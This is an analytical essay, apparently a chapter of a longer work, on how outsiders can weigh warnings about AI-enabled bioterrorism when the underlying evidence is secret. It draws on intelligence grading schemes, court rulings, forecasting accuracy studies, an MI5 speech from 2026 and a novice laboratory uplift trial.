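*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues, based on two survey experiments, that when unnamed officials leak part of a secret, public support for military force can rise because people infer that the policy is succeeding. If partial leaks also make warnings about AI more persuasive, an anonymous briefing could persuade more people than a redacted report, even though the report contains far more that someone could check.

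### An argument over evidence that researchers could not share

In 2023, a blogger argued that research on open-source AI and bioterrorism was closer to advocacy than to science. One of the blogger's main complaints was that key studies had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether language models helped people more than an internet search would. An employee of SecureBio, a non-profit that had produced some of the research, replied in the comments.

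The employee agreed that none of the papers showed that current models increased the risk, and said they would like to see a version of one SecureBio study with a control group that had no language model. But they thought the blogger had overlooked information hazards. They wrote that people who work on biological risk base their views partly on information they can't share, and that these people's behavior makes more sense once you know that. The employee added that someone who has misread an example is still wrong even if the example is too dangerous to share.

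The blogger replied that an organization seeking laws on the basis of secret information has to be above reproach in its reasoning, its funding and its biases. He or she said it should make its public reasoning easy to follow, say what evidence would show that language models don't add to the risk, and invite trusted critics to work with it, paying them for their time. The employee doubted that secret evidence was so unusual in security law and gave laws about spying as an example.

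They then split the case for one policy into four steps. The policy would make developers liable for misuse if they release a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and alter it. The first step was that models without safeguards would soon meet the blogger's criteria for being dangerous, if they did not already. The second was that finished models would have safeguards, and the third was that anyone with the weights could easily remove those safeguards. The fourth was that liability would encourage developers to build safeguards that people can't remove and to estimate misuse more carefully. As far as the employee knew, only the first step depended on anything hazardous to publish.

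This breakdown is more useful than a general appeal to secret knowledge because outsiders can see which premise they have to take on trust, and economists and lawyers can challenge the rest. It also supports the blogger's complaint about control groups. The danger of publishing might explain why SecureBio withheld its most alarming examples, but it can't explain a missing control group, because an experimenter can add one without revealing anything dangerous.

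David Thorstad's experience makes the demand for outside critics harder to dismiss. Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that many people in the effective altruism movement overestimate biological risks. Before publishing his criticism, he asked senior people in the movement, including some who worked on biosecurity, what specific danger they had in mind. They told him the details were too hazardous to share. By his account, they also refused his suggestion to take their concerns to a leading government health agency or the CIA for an independent assessment. One of them said they understood why he couldn't believe them. Fear that the details would become public is a weak reason to refuse an assessment by agencies that handle secrets every day.

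### How much of the secrecy hazard can explain

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of the research organization Epoch AI examined how eight AI companies reported their biological tests. They found that the companies often described unpublished tests so briefly that outsiders could not tell what the tests measured. Ho and Berg think the danger of releasing details is probably a valid reason for some of this, but unlikely to be the only one, because the companies also left out details that looked harmless.

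The main example is the weapons-planning trial for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said that a fivefold improvement over people using only the internet would indicate significant additional risk. The internet-only group scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be a score of 125%. That is possible only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic didn't give the range, although knowing the maximum score wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

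Ho and Berg give two other examples of missing details that seemed safe to publish: how hard the testers worked to get the best performance out of a model, and who did the red teaming. They also found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk at all. It is hard to see how a company could endanger anyone by saying that it had run a test.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 card, published a year later, fills some of these gaps with pass marks and human comparison scores, but it still omits most reviewers' names and the size of the effect in the chemistry trial. The card shows that a developer can publish much more than Ho and Berg found in most cases, though one company's card can't show whether the industry has improved.

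Comparisons between companies are probably the best public evidence of how often hazard prevents disclosure. If one developer publishes its sample sizes and comparison scores without apparent harm, another can't easily claim that the same kind of number is too dangerous to publish. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations in the Claude Opus 4 card and four in OpenAI's card for its o3 and o4-mini models, and Anthropic also gave more detail about each one. They also noticed that OpenAI's biology section was substantially shorter than those for its earlier o1 and o3-mini models. More capable models may justify withholding dangerous details, but not describing fewer tests.

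Organizations sometimes leave out harmless details for reasons other than weak evidence. An employee of one biosecurity funder wrote in 2023 that the organization could be much more open without revealing anything hazardous. The employee cited the time needed to write things up, relations with possible donors and worries about public image as obstacles. Anthropic may have left out the size of the chemistry result because the comparison group had only three people, so any figure would be very rough. Outsiders should allow for such reasons, but they should still apply the table's lower rows to a missing sample size and its top row, at most, to a missing protocol.

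An outside reviewer who has read the deleted passages, as METR did for one of Anthropic's earlier reports, could supply a better estimate. The reviewer could report how many deletions removed something dangerous and how many removed something merely awkward, without revealing the content. That count would be very close to the percentage outsiders need.

### What a claimant can publish safely

Most warnings contain some dangerous details and many harmless ones, so a claimant can usually publish the harmless ones and withhold the rest. The table shows what someone reporting a secret trial could normally make public.

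| What to publish | What outsiders can judge from it | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The design | Whether the trial could have shown that the model gave no help | The tasks and the materials |
| The sample size | How easily chance could explain the result | Nothing |
| The comparison group | Whether the model helped more than other tools | Nothing, if the tools are ordinary ones |
| The effect size | Whether the help was large enough to matter | Separate results for each step, which could show where the model helps most |
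| The reviewers | Whether they had the right skills and were free to disagree | The names of people whom publicity would endanger |
| What would refute the claim | Whether the claimant could have turned out to be wrong | The dangerous content of the test |

Here is an invented summary that follows the table. Sixty biology graduates each wrote a plan, and half had access to the AI system. Graders, who didn't know which plans came from which group, gave the AI group an average score of 62 out of 100 and the other group 41. Before the trial, the company said it would drop its warning if the gap was under 10 points. Two of the five outside reviewers thought the tasks were too easy.

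Nobody could make a weapon with that paragraph. A statistician could ask how much the scores varied, and a virologist could ask the two dissenting reviewers what they would have tested instead. If the company said only that a model "provides significant uplift", neither would have anything specific to question. If the company has to delay publishing even a result that looks harmless, it can seal a prediction and reveal it later.

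Partial disclosure lets claimants choose which parts to show, so a company should also say how many trials it ran. The unraveling argument applies to each item separately, so if a company publishes the design, the sample size and the reviewers but not the effect size, outsiders should suspect that the effect was small.

### What courts require when evidence is secret

Judges have had to decide how much of a secret case the other side must hear. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Britain detained some foreign nationals without trial as suspected terrorists. They could appeal to a tribunal, which heard part of the evidence in closed session. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate argued for the detainee in those sessions, but generally could not speak to him after seeing the secret material.

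In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that a detainee must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. The government could keep its sources and documents secret, but if it gave the detainee only general assertions, it could not detain him based solely or decisively on secret evidence. British lawyers call the summary a detainee must receive a "gist".

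The court's rulings on individual detainees show how specific a gist has to be. It accepted the procedure for men who knew that the government accused them of buying particular telecommunications equipment, or of meeting named suspects at particular times and places, because they could answer such allegations, for example with an alibi. It found a violation for two men accused of raising money for terrorists, because the government had disclosed evidence that large sums had passed through a bank account but nothing connecting the money to terrorism.

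Outsiders who read the Mythos 5 card are in a similar position to those two men. The card reports good scores on virology questions, but most of the evidence connecting those scores to what a weapons team could do is unpublished.

The comparison is imperfect because a detainee knows where he was on a given date, while an outsider can seldom contradict a laboratory result from personal knowledge. A state should also have to show more to lock someone up than a company should to warn the public. Still, in both settings a gist can give a capable opponent something definite to challenge. For a claim about AI, that opponent would usually be another scientist.

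In *Al Rawi v Security Service* (2011), former Guantánamo detainees sued the British security services, which they accused of complicity in their mistreatment. The government wanted the trial judge to consider evidence that the claimants could not see. The UK Supreme Court held that courts had no power to allow this in an ordinary civil trial unless Parliament authorized it, which Parliament did in 2013.

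Lord Kerr, one of the judges, rejected the assumption that a judge who sees everything must be better placed to reach a fair result. He warned that evidence nobody has been able to challenge may mislead. Someone who reads a one-sided file and fully allows for its gaps should do no worse than someone who reads nothing, but people often fail to allow for those gaps.

His warning also applies to reviewers of AI companies' secret evidence. A reviewer who reads the complete file on a trial sees more than the public does, but may hear only the company's explanation of it. Paying critics to take part, as the blogger proposes, would give the reviewer someone to argue the other side, much as a special advocate does for a detainee. A company could show the same file to a specialist who believes its warnings and to one who has publicly doubted them. Without describing the file's contents, the two could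 then publish their separate estimates of the uplift and say how much they had disagreed before reading it.

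## How intelligence services grade sources, and how much secret information adds

Intelligence analysts are often outsiders themselves. An analyst in London who reads that a foreign laboratory has bought new equipment usually hasn't met the informant, can't question him and may not know his name. She still has to tell a minister, who knows even less, how much to believe. In a lecture that MI5 published, its director general, Ken McCallum, said that few of his staff refer to Bayes' theorem by name, but that it underpins their daily work. They have to keep examining "the reliability and credibility of the sources" and decide how far to rely on incomplete knowledge.

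### Two grades for each report

NATO countries grade a report with a letter for the source and a number for the information. British naval intelligence introduced the scheme around the start of the Second World War, so it is often called the Admiralty system.

| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
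| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter grade depends on the source's record and access, and the number on how well the information fits what else the analyst knows. A trusted informant whose rumor contradicts every other report might get B5. An anonymous tip about a building might get F1 if satellite photographs later show the building. On a single scale, both reports could get a middling grade, and a reader couldn't tell which one came from the trusted informant.

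An F means the grader has no usable history for the source. It does not rank below an E, which means the source has a history of being wrong. The same person can deserve different letters on different subjects. A former employee of an AI company might be a B on what managers said in meetings and an F on whether a virology result was impressive.

### Why the two grades tend to merge

Graders are supposed to choose the letter and the number separately, but they often don't. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), in *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment*, found that the two grades US Army personnel gave a report mostly moved together, so a report from a B source tended to get a 2. Samet (1975), in *Quantitative Interpretation of Two Qualitative Scales Used to Rate Military Intelligence*, asked a few dozen Army officers how likely reports with various grades were to be true. The officers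 treated the scales as related, gave the number more weight than the letter, and disagreed about what the same grade meant.

Some overlap between the letter and number grades is reasonable, since reliable sources do send in more true reports. But if the grader picks the number because of the letter, a reader who treats the two as separate evidence will mistakenly count the same evidence twice. In the earlier invented example, a likelihood ratio of 3 raised an outsider's estimate from 10% to 25%. Suppose that ratio reflects the source's record, and the grader writes B for that record and then 2 for the same reason. A reader who multiplies the odds by 3 for each grade will end up at 50% instead of 25%.

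*Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) argues that the letter-and-number system makes subjective judgments look exact. Nobody has defined "usually reliable" as a percentage, and the system doesn't specify whether an A4 report is more believable than a D2. It also encourages graders to treat reliability as a fixed trait of a source. The top number grade requires confirmation, although a true report may have only one source and many sources may repeat a false one. Irwin and Mandel recommend that graders give a numerical probability that the information is accurate, discuss it with the people who collected the information, and revise it as more comes in.

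A grade applies to a report, not to the conclusions people draw from it, so even a perfect grade doesn't show that the report is relevant. "The model outscored the average expert on virology questions" could deserve an A1 and still be weak evidence about whether a terrorist group could make a biological weapon.

### The American rules for stating a conclusion

In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office responsible, later recalled that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. A State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

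Intelligence Community Directive 203 is meant to prevent this. The US Director of National Intelligence first issued it in 2007, after the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's weapons, and replaced it with a fuller version in 2015. It ties words to ranges:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
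| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must also distinguish probability from confidence, which describes how good the basis for a judgment is. Someone about to toss an ordinary coin can put heads at 50% with high confidence. If the coin might be weighted in an unknown direction, 50% is still the best estimate, but a few practice tosses could change it a lot. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers mix them up.

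Two other rules matter for warnings about AI. Analysts have to distinguish what their sources reported from their own assumptions and conclusions, and they should say what new information would change their minds.

Here is an invented warning in the usual public style: "AI could soon allow terrorists to build biological weapons." After the directive's rules, it might become:

> We judge it very unlikely (5–20%) that a group without trained biologists will produce a working biological weapon with help from a public AI system before the end of 2028. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on two laboratory trials and we know of no real attempt. We assume such a group would have equipment no better than that of the volunteers in those trials. We would raise the estimate if novices completed the laboratory work in a larger trial, and lower it if outside testers failed for a year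 to get past the AI system's safeguards.

Nothing that happens by 2028 can disprove the first version, because "could" fits a probability of 1% as well as 70%. The second version reveals nothing dangerous, and people with different knowledge can challenge different parts of it. A police officer, for example, might know that the assumption about equipment is wrong.

The rewritten version also sounds much less alarming, though a 5–20% chance of an event of this kind would be frightening. The directive's scale is a worse fit for rarer events, because its lowest band starts at 1%. The safeguard described earlier was worth its cost at any probability above 0.2%, so a legislator weighing it needs to know whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. For rare catastrophes, analysts should therefore give a numerical probability.

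### How accurate secret forecasts have been

A judgment that follows these rules is easier to check but can still be wrong. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) is the largest published check of intelligence forecasts. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa. Between 2005 and 2011, the unit's analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts, which the researchers compared with what happened.

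They measured calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, and discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning can be perfectly calibrated, but she has no discrimination, so her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

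The Canadian analysts did well on both. Their probabilities accounted for roughly three-quarters of the variation in outcomes, where perfect discrimination would account for all of it. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. Their main calibration error was underconfidence, as events they called likely happened even more often than they had forecast. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. Mandel and Barnes removed much of the error afterwards by moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 100%.

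The unit was unusual in keeping numerical scores, and Barnes had been its director. The analysts chose what to forecast, and some forecasts are easy, such as that a secure government will survive the next six months. Most importantly, the study had no comparison group. It shows that people with access to secrets forecast well, but they might have done as well with newspapers and a good knowledge of the region.

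### Forecasters with and without secrets

In a forecasting competition that the US government began in 2011, members of the public answered hundreds of questions about world events, such as whether a leader would leave office by a given date. Meanwhile, government employees with security clearances answered some of the same questions on a classified prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. This made it possible to compare the two groups' forecasts.

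*Assessing the Accuracy of Geopolitical Forecasts from the US Intelligence Community's Prediction Market* (Goldstein et al., 2015) compared forecasts from the classified market with those of public forecasters on more than 100 questions. The public forecasters belonged to the Good Judgment Project, a research team whose leaders included the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The project's best method of combining their forecasts had an average error about a third lower than the classified market's. This seems to be the origin of the popular claim that amateurs beat CIA analysts by 30%.

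The comparison does not fully support that claim. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, in *Comparing Top Forecasters and Domain Experts* (2022), point out that the project's winning method was a formula that gave more weight to people with good records and pushed the combined forecast away from 50%. The intelligence side had only a thinly traded prediction market. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the classified one, so much of the gap came from how the forecasts were combined.

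Even a tie between the two markets counts against the value of secret information. But the cleared participants were volunteers who traded alongside their regular jobs, and nobody knows how often they used their access to check classified reports first.

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative Evaluation of the Forecast Accuracy of Analysis Reports and a Prediction Market*, instead compared the accuracy of that classified market with that of the intelligence community's ordinary written reports. The reports seldom gave numbers, so five analysts who hadn't written them read each one and estimated the probability it implied. The market's forecasts were significantly more accurate than these estimates.

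Mandel (2019) replied in *Too Soon to Tell if the US Intelligence Community Prediction Market Is More Accurate than Intelligence Reports*. The five analysts recorded their own forecasts before reading each report, and the probabilities they later attributed to the reports closely tracked those forecasts. They may have read their own opinions into vague prose. If so, nobody knows how accurate the reports were, which is a fair argument for using numbers.

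Mandel also found that the five analysts' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's before they read the reports, and marginally more accurate than the market's afterwards. This comparison comes closer than the other studies to measuring what an intelligence report adds for a given reader, and the gain looks small. But it involved only five people, all professionals who already knew a good deal.

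A better test would randomly assign analysts to work with or without the classified files and give everyone the same questions. Until someone publishes such a test, outsiders have little reason to give a forecast about world politics much extra weight just because the forecaster has seen classified information.

### Why biology may be different

Access to secret information ought to help more in judging an AI model's abilities than it did in the forecasting studies. Newspapers cover elections and wars in detail, so the public can find most of what matters about them. But reporters can't run a model without its safeguards, so the developer's test results may contain nearly all the direct evidence of what the model can do. An outsider who guesses from public material could be badly wrong.

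The Canadian forecasters' good scores don't carry over to warnings about AI and biological weapons. Those forecasters learned within months or a few years whether they had been right, and they could draw on decades of coups and ceasefires. Nobody has a comparable history of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and analysts who get no feedback have no particular reason to be well calibrated. Claims about capability are also hard to score, since a model might be able to help a group that never tries to build a weapon.

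Intelligence services and AI companies also hold different kinds of secrets. An informant may reveal that a group wants a weapon without knowing whether its plan would work in a laboratory. Intelligence on state weapons programs has been wrong in both directions. Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet biological program until one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989, and in 2002 the United States wrongly concluded that Iraq had biological weapons. Equipment for making weapons can look much like equipment for making vaccines, so analysts can draw the wrong conclusion about what happens in a building even from an accurate report.

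### The MI5 warning of October 2026

On October 13, 2026, McCallum gave his annual speech on threats to Britain at MI5's headquarters in London. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes his remarks on biology most fully. He said that, among forms of misuse, he gave most weight to AI's potential to "change the stakes on existing or even new bioweapons", which he introduced with the words "not yet realised".

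When he took questions afterwards, McCallum said that many terrorists have wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for at least 25 years and have found them hard to get. He said AI could give such people dangerous knowledge, a risk he called "not yet manifest". He added that relatively unsophisticated groups might gain capability if guardrails "do not function as intended". He described AI generating new pathogens as a separate possibility.

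In the reported remarks, McCallum said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods, but he didn't claim that any had used it to work on a biological weapon. The difference suggests that MI5 had found no such case, or at least none it was willing to mention.

News reports dropped some of the hedges within hours. NDTV's *Iran, Russia, AI, Terrorists*, a news agency summary, reports that his greatest concern about misuse is terrorists developing bioweapons or creating new pathogens, but omits his caveat that this hasn't happened. Egypt Independent's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), which carries CNN's report, keeps that caveat but says the danger depends on whether governments enact guardrails effectively. In LBC's direct quotation, the danger depends on whether the guardrails work, which would lead a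 reader to look to the engineers at AI companies rather than to Parliament.

LBC's *'In this new world, we should expect to be tested'* (2026) quotes McCallum as saying, "These risks are real." A risk can be real whether its probability is 0.1% or 50%, and in the reported remarks he gave no probability, date or level of confidence for the biological danger.

British officials can be more specific when they choose. When he spoke, the national terrorism threat level was "severe", which means that an attack is "highly likely", according to ProtectUK's *Terrorism threat levels* (2026). NDTV gives the period as the next six months. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. The country's cyber security agency also expects that by 2028 attackers will "likely" be using AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure,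 according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.

McCallum also vouched for his own judgment. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) quotes him saying that he has received reports of "untold thousands" of threats over 30 years and is "not easy to alarm". In effect he is claiming to raise few false alarms, but his 30 years of experience are in judging bomb plots rather than biology.

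It would be a mistake to give the whole speech one grade, because the claims in it have different support. These are grades that an outsider could defend:

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists have tried to use AI for reconnaissance and attack planning | B2 | MI5 investigates such people itself, and its cases often reach court |
| Many terrorists have long wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons | B1 | The public record of groups such as Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda confirms it |
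| AI could give less skilled people dangerous biological knowledge if guardrails fail | F3 | MI5 has no public record on such claims, and published evidence supports this one only in part |
| AI could generate new pathogens | F6 | The remarks don't specify who would do it, when, or with what resources |

Some people would object to the B. *Spook season with McCallum* (2024), an editorial in the left-wing British newspaper the *Morning Star*, complained about McCallum's 2024 speech, in which he accused Russia and Iran of trying to cause "mayhem" on British streets. It remarked that the evidence was, of course, "too sensitive to share", and accused the security services of a history of publicizing bogus evidence for political reasons. Iraq gives that accusation some basis. But part of what McCallum said about Russia has since been tested in court. In 2025, a London court dealt with several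 men convicted over an arson attack on a warehouse holding aid for Ukraine, which prosecutors linked to Russia's Wagner group. Courts sometimes check MI5's claims about plots in this way, so a B seems fair for those claims and an F for the biology.

The main biological claim gets a 3 because the evidence from other sources is mixed. Anthropic's trials found that its models helped people write better plans, but its small laboratory pilot found no sign of uplift. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete the whole design of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists routinely use.

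enikos.gr's *MI5*, which relays a Guardian analysis, quotes Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London. She is more worried about states and organizations that already have scientists and laboratories, because there AI amplifies expertise instead of removing the need for it. She thinks AI would currently do less for the unsophisticated groups McCallum discussed in the answer. She and McCallum could both be right about the direction of the risk and still disagree about which safeguards to fund first.

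Some endorsements of the speech add no evidence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (2026), the extremism expert Farah Pandith welcomes the speech's attention to AI. Her example is a fake newsreader that Islamic State supporters generated for propaganda, which has no bearing on whether AI helps with laboratory work.

There is a case for raising the F to a C. McCallum announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, based at MI5, which he said would "separate the bluster from the realities", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*. El Balad's *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني*, citing Politico, reports that the centre will bring in the AI Security Institute. People who test models would then work alongside people who study terrorists, and assessing the claim takes both kinds of knowledge. But good access doesn't amount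 to a track record, and the centre has hardly had time to build one.

El Balad also reports that the centre is partly meant to stop departments from issuing conflicting assessments. Ministers will find a single view easier to use, but outsiders will no longer see where the departments disagreed. If several departments repeat the centre's conclusion, they will count as one source. If the centre published dated estimates in the terms of the British yardstick and noted any dissent, outsiders could score them and replace the F with a letter based on the centre's record.

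## What a track record can show

Few people who warn about AI and biological weapons have a track record that outsiders could score, and many of their statements could never be scored.

A usable record is a list of dated claims that are specific enough for opponents to agree on whether they came true, and that have had time to come true or fail. The list must be complete, including false alarms (warnings about dangers that turned out not to exist) and misses (real dangers that the claimant overlooked or denied). Misses are easy to forget because there is often no statement to record. One miss was in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which left out the contractor platforms whose filters weren't running. Outsiders know about it only because the company disclosed the lapse.

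Anyone who scores companies on their warnings should also score skeptics on their reassurances. For example, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of published research, concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, although it also found much of the research speculative.

### Counting false alarms as well as hits

The usual measure of a forecaster is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

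*Brier score = average of (outcome − probability)²*

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Exaggeration also raises the expected score. Someone who thinks a danger is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.30 if she says 100%.

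In this invented example, three forecasters each assess the same 20 possible dangers, four of which turn out to be real. Any probability above 50% counts as a warning.

| Forecaster | Real dangers that drew a warning | False alarms | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90% every time | 4 of 4 | 16 | 0.65 |
| Says 80% for four dangers, three of them real, and 10% for the rest | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0.09 |
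| Says 20% every time | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.16 |

The first forecaster did much worse than someone who says 50% every time. But a journalist who looked back only at the four real dangers would rank her best of the three, since she warned about all of them. This mistake is easy to make because the news covers real dangers but usually not false alarms.

Forecasting scores hardly separate good forecasters from bad ones when the event is very rare. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. Both expect almost every year to pass without one, so it would take about 190 epidemic-free years in a row to favor the lower figure by 10 to 1. A useful track record therefore has to consist of smaller claims that can be checked sooner, such as how a model will score on a test or how novices will do in a laboratory.

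### Three right out of four

Suppose someone has made four checkable claims and three were right. An outsider who starts by treating every level of reliability from 0% to 100% as equally likely can use a formula that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

*expected reliability = (correct claims + 1) ÷ (all claims + 2)*

Suppose 3 of a claimant's 4 checked claims were right. Under Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of correct claims and two to the total, the estimate of the claimant's reliability is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. But the 90% interval is wide: there is a 90% probability that the true reliability is between about 34% and 92%, and a 19% chance that the claimant is right less than half the time. If 30 claims out of 40 were right, the same proportion, the estimate would be 74% and the interval would narrow to about 62% to 84%.

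Few claimants have even four resolved claims on this subject. The formula also requires the claims to be independent. A company that correctly predicts how four versions of one model will score on one test has probably been right four times for the same reason, which is weaker evidence than four separate successes. A short bad record is equally weak evidence. A claimant whose only checkable claim was wrong still has an expected reliability of 33%, which is not low enough to justify ignoring the next warning.

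### Why warnings about weapons are hard to score

A warning can prompt safeguards that prevent the attack that would have confirmed it. If a company strengthens its filters after a warning and no attack follows, the filters may have worked or the danger may never have existed. Suppose that if the warning is true, the chance of an attack within five years is 20% without new safeguards and 2% with them. If the warning is false, there will be no attack. An outsider who initially gives the warning a 50% chance of being true should lower that to about 44% after five years with no attack and no new safeguards, but only to about 49.5% if the safeguards were in place.

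This defense can be fair, but a dishonest claimant can also use it indefinitely. Outsiders can partly get around it by looking at cases where nobody applied the safeguard, such as models whose weights anyone can download. They can also ask for a test of the model with its safeguards removed. Such a test could show whether the model would help a novice, without waiting for an attack.

A claim that AI "could" help terrorists is hard to score because no number of years without an attack can refute it, while one AI-assisted attack would confirm it. Someone who only ever says "could" can therefore build a record with some correct warnings and no false alarms.

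A claimant may also have a good record on the wrong subject. A developer that predicts its models' test scores well evidently understands its models, but it may know very little about how many people want to carry out an attack or how many of them the police would catch. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to estimate how AI capabilities affect the risk of an attack, using historical cases and expert estimates. In one scenario, AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and a study of the operational side of an attack also finds significant effects. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median figures, but all of the forecasts were very uncertain. No trial could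 check the 0.6% figure, although a laboratory trial could check the 10-point increase.

Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, earned mostly on questions about world politics. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that they generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than specialists did. The two groups' medians were closest, at 1% and 0.85%, for catastrophes from natural pathogens, which also have the longest history to learn from.

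### Experts who expected slower progress

Since 2025, public results have tested a few of the things that specialists believed, in some cases partly on the basis of private knowledge.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028.

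Participants then estimated how that figure would change if AI could do various things. If AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the experts' median rose to 1.5%. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median rose to 1.25%. In that second case, it fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards harder to get around and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Oddly, the test score raised the estimate more than half of non-experts being able to make a virus did, so these conditional figures are probably quite rough.

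Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the best virology team until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio made the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the team by April 2025.

Experts don't necessarily put the yearly risk at 1.5% now. Those who expected the milestone in the 2030s may have imagined an AI system that was also much more capable in other ways, and they might decide that the test was easier than they had thought. A later survey provides some evidence for this. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters about a very similar outbreak, months after o3 had passed the milestone. Their median was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the panels had different members and some people in the second may not have heard about o3.

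### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI's knowledge of biology helps beginners do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped lab. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without their safety filters. The five tasks used low-risk materials and together modeled the process of building a virus. Not everyone attempted every task, partly because participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

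The trial's main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants can swing a result like this.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to AI more than doubling it.

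Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. At the success rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If a trial of a useless model would find no significant difference 95% of the time, that result is only 1.5 times as likely when the model doesn't help as when it doubles the odds, and 3.5 times as likely as when it triples them. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large benefit but weak evidence against a modest one.

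Parry and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result before it was available.

| Median forecast of success on all core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work, but their forecasts were furthest off because they overestimated how well the novices would do. They had expected AI to multiply success by only about 1.3, which is close to the researchers' later estimate. The superforecasters had expected AI to double success, so they may have overestimated its effect. The groups were small, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

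Specialists expected AI to succeed on the virology test later than it did, and then expected too much of it in the laboratory trial. Someone who concluded from the first error that experts always underestimate AI would have been wrong about the trial.

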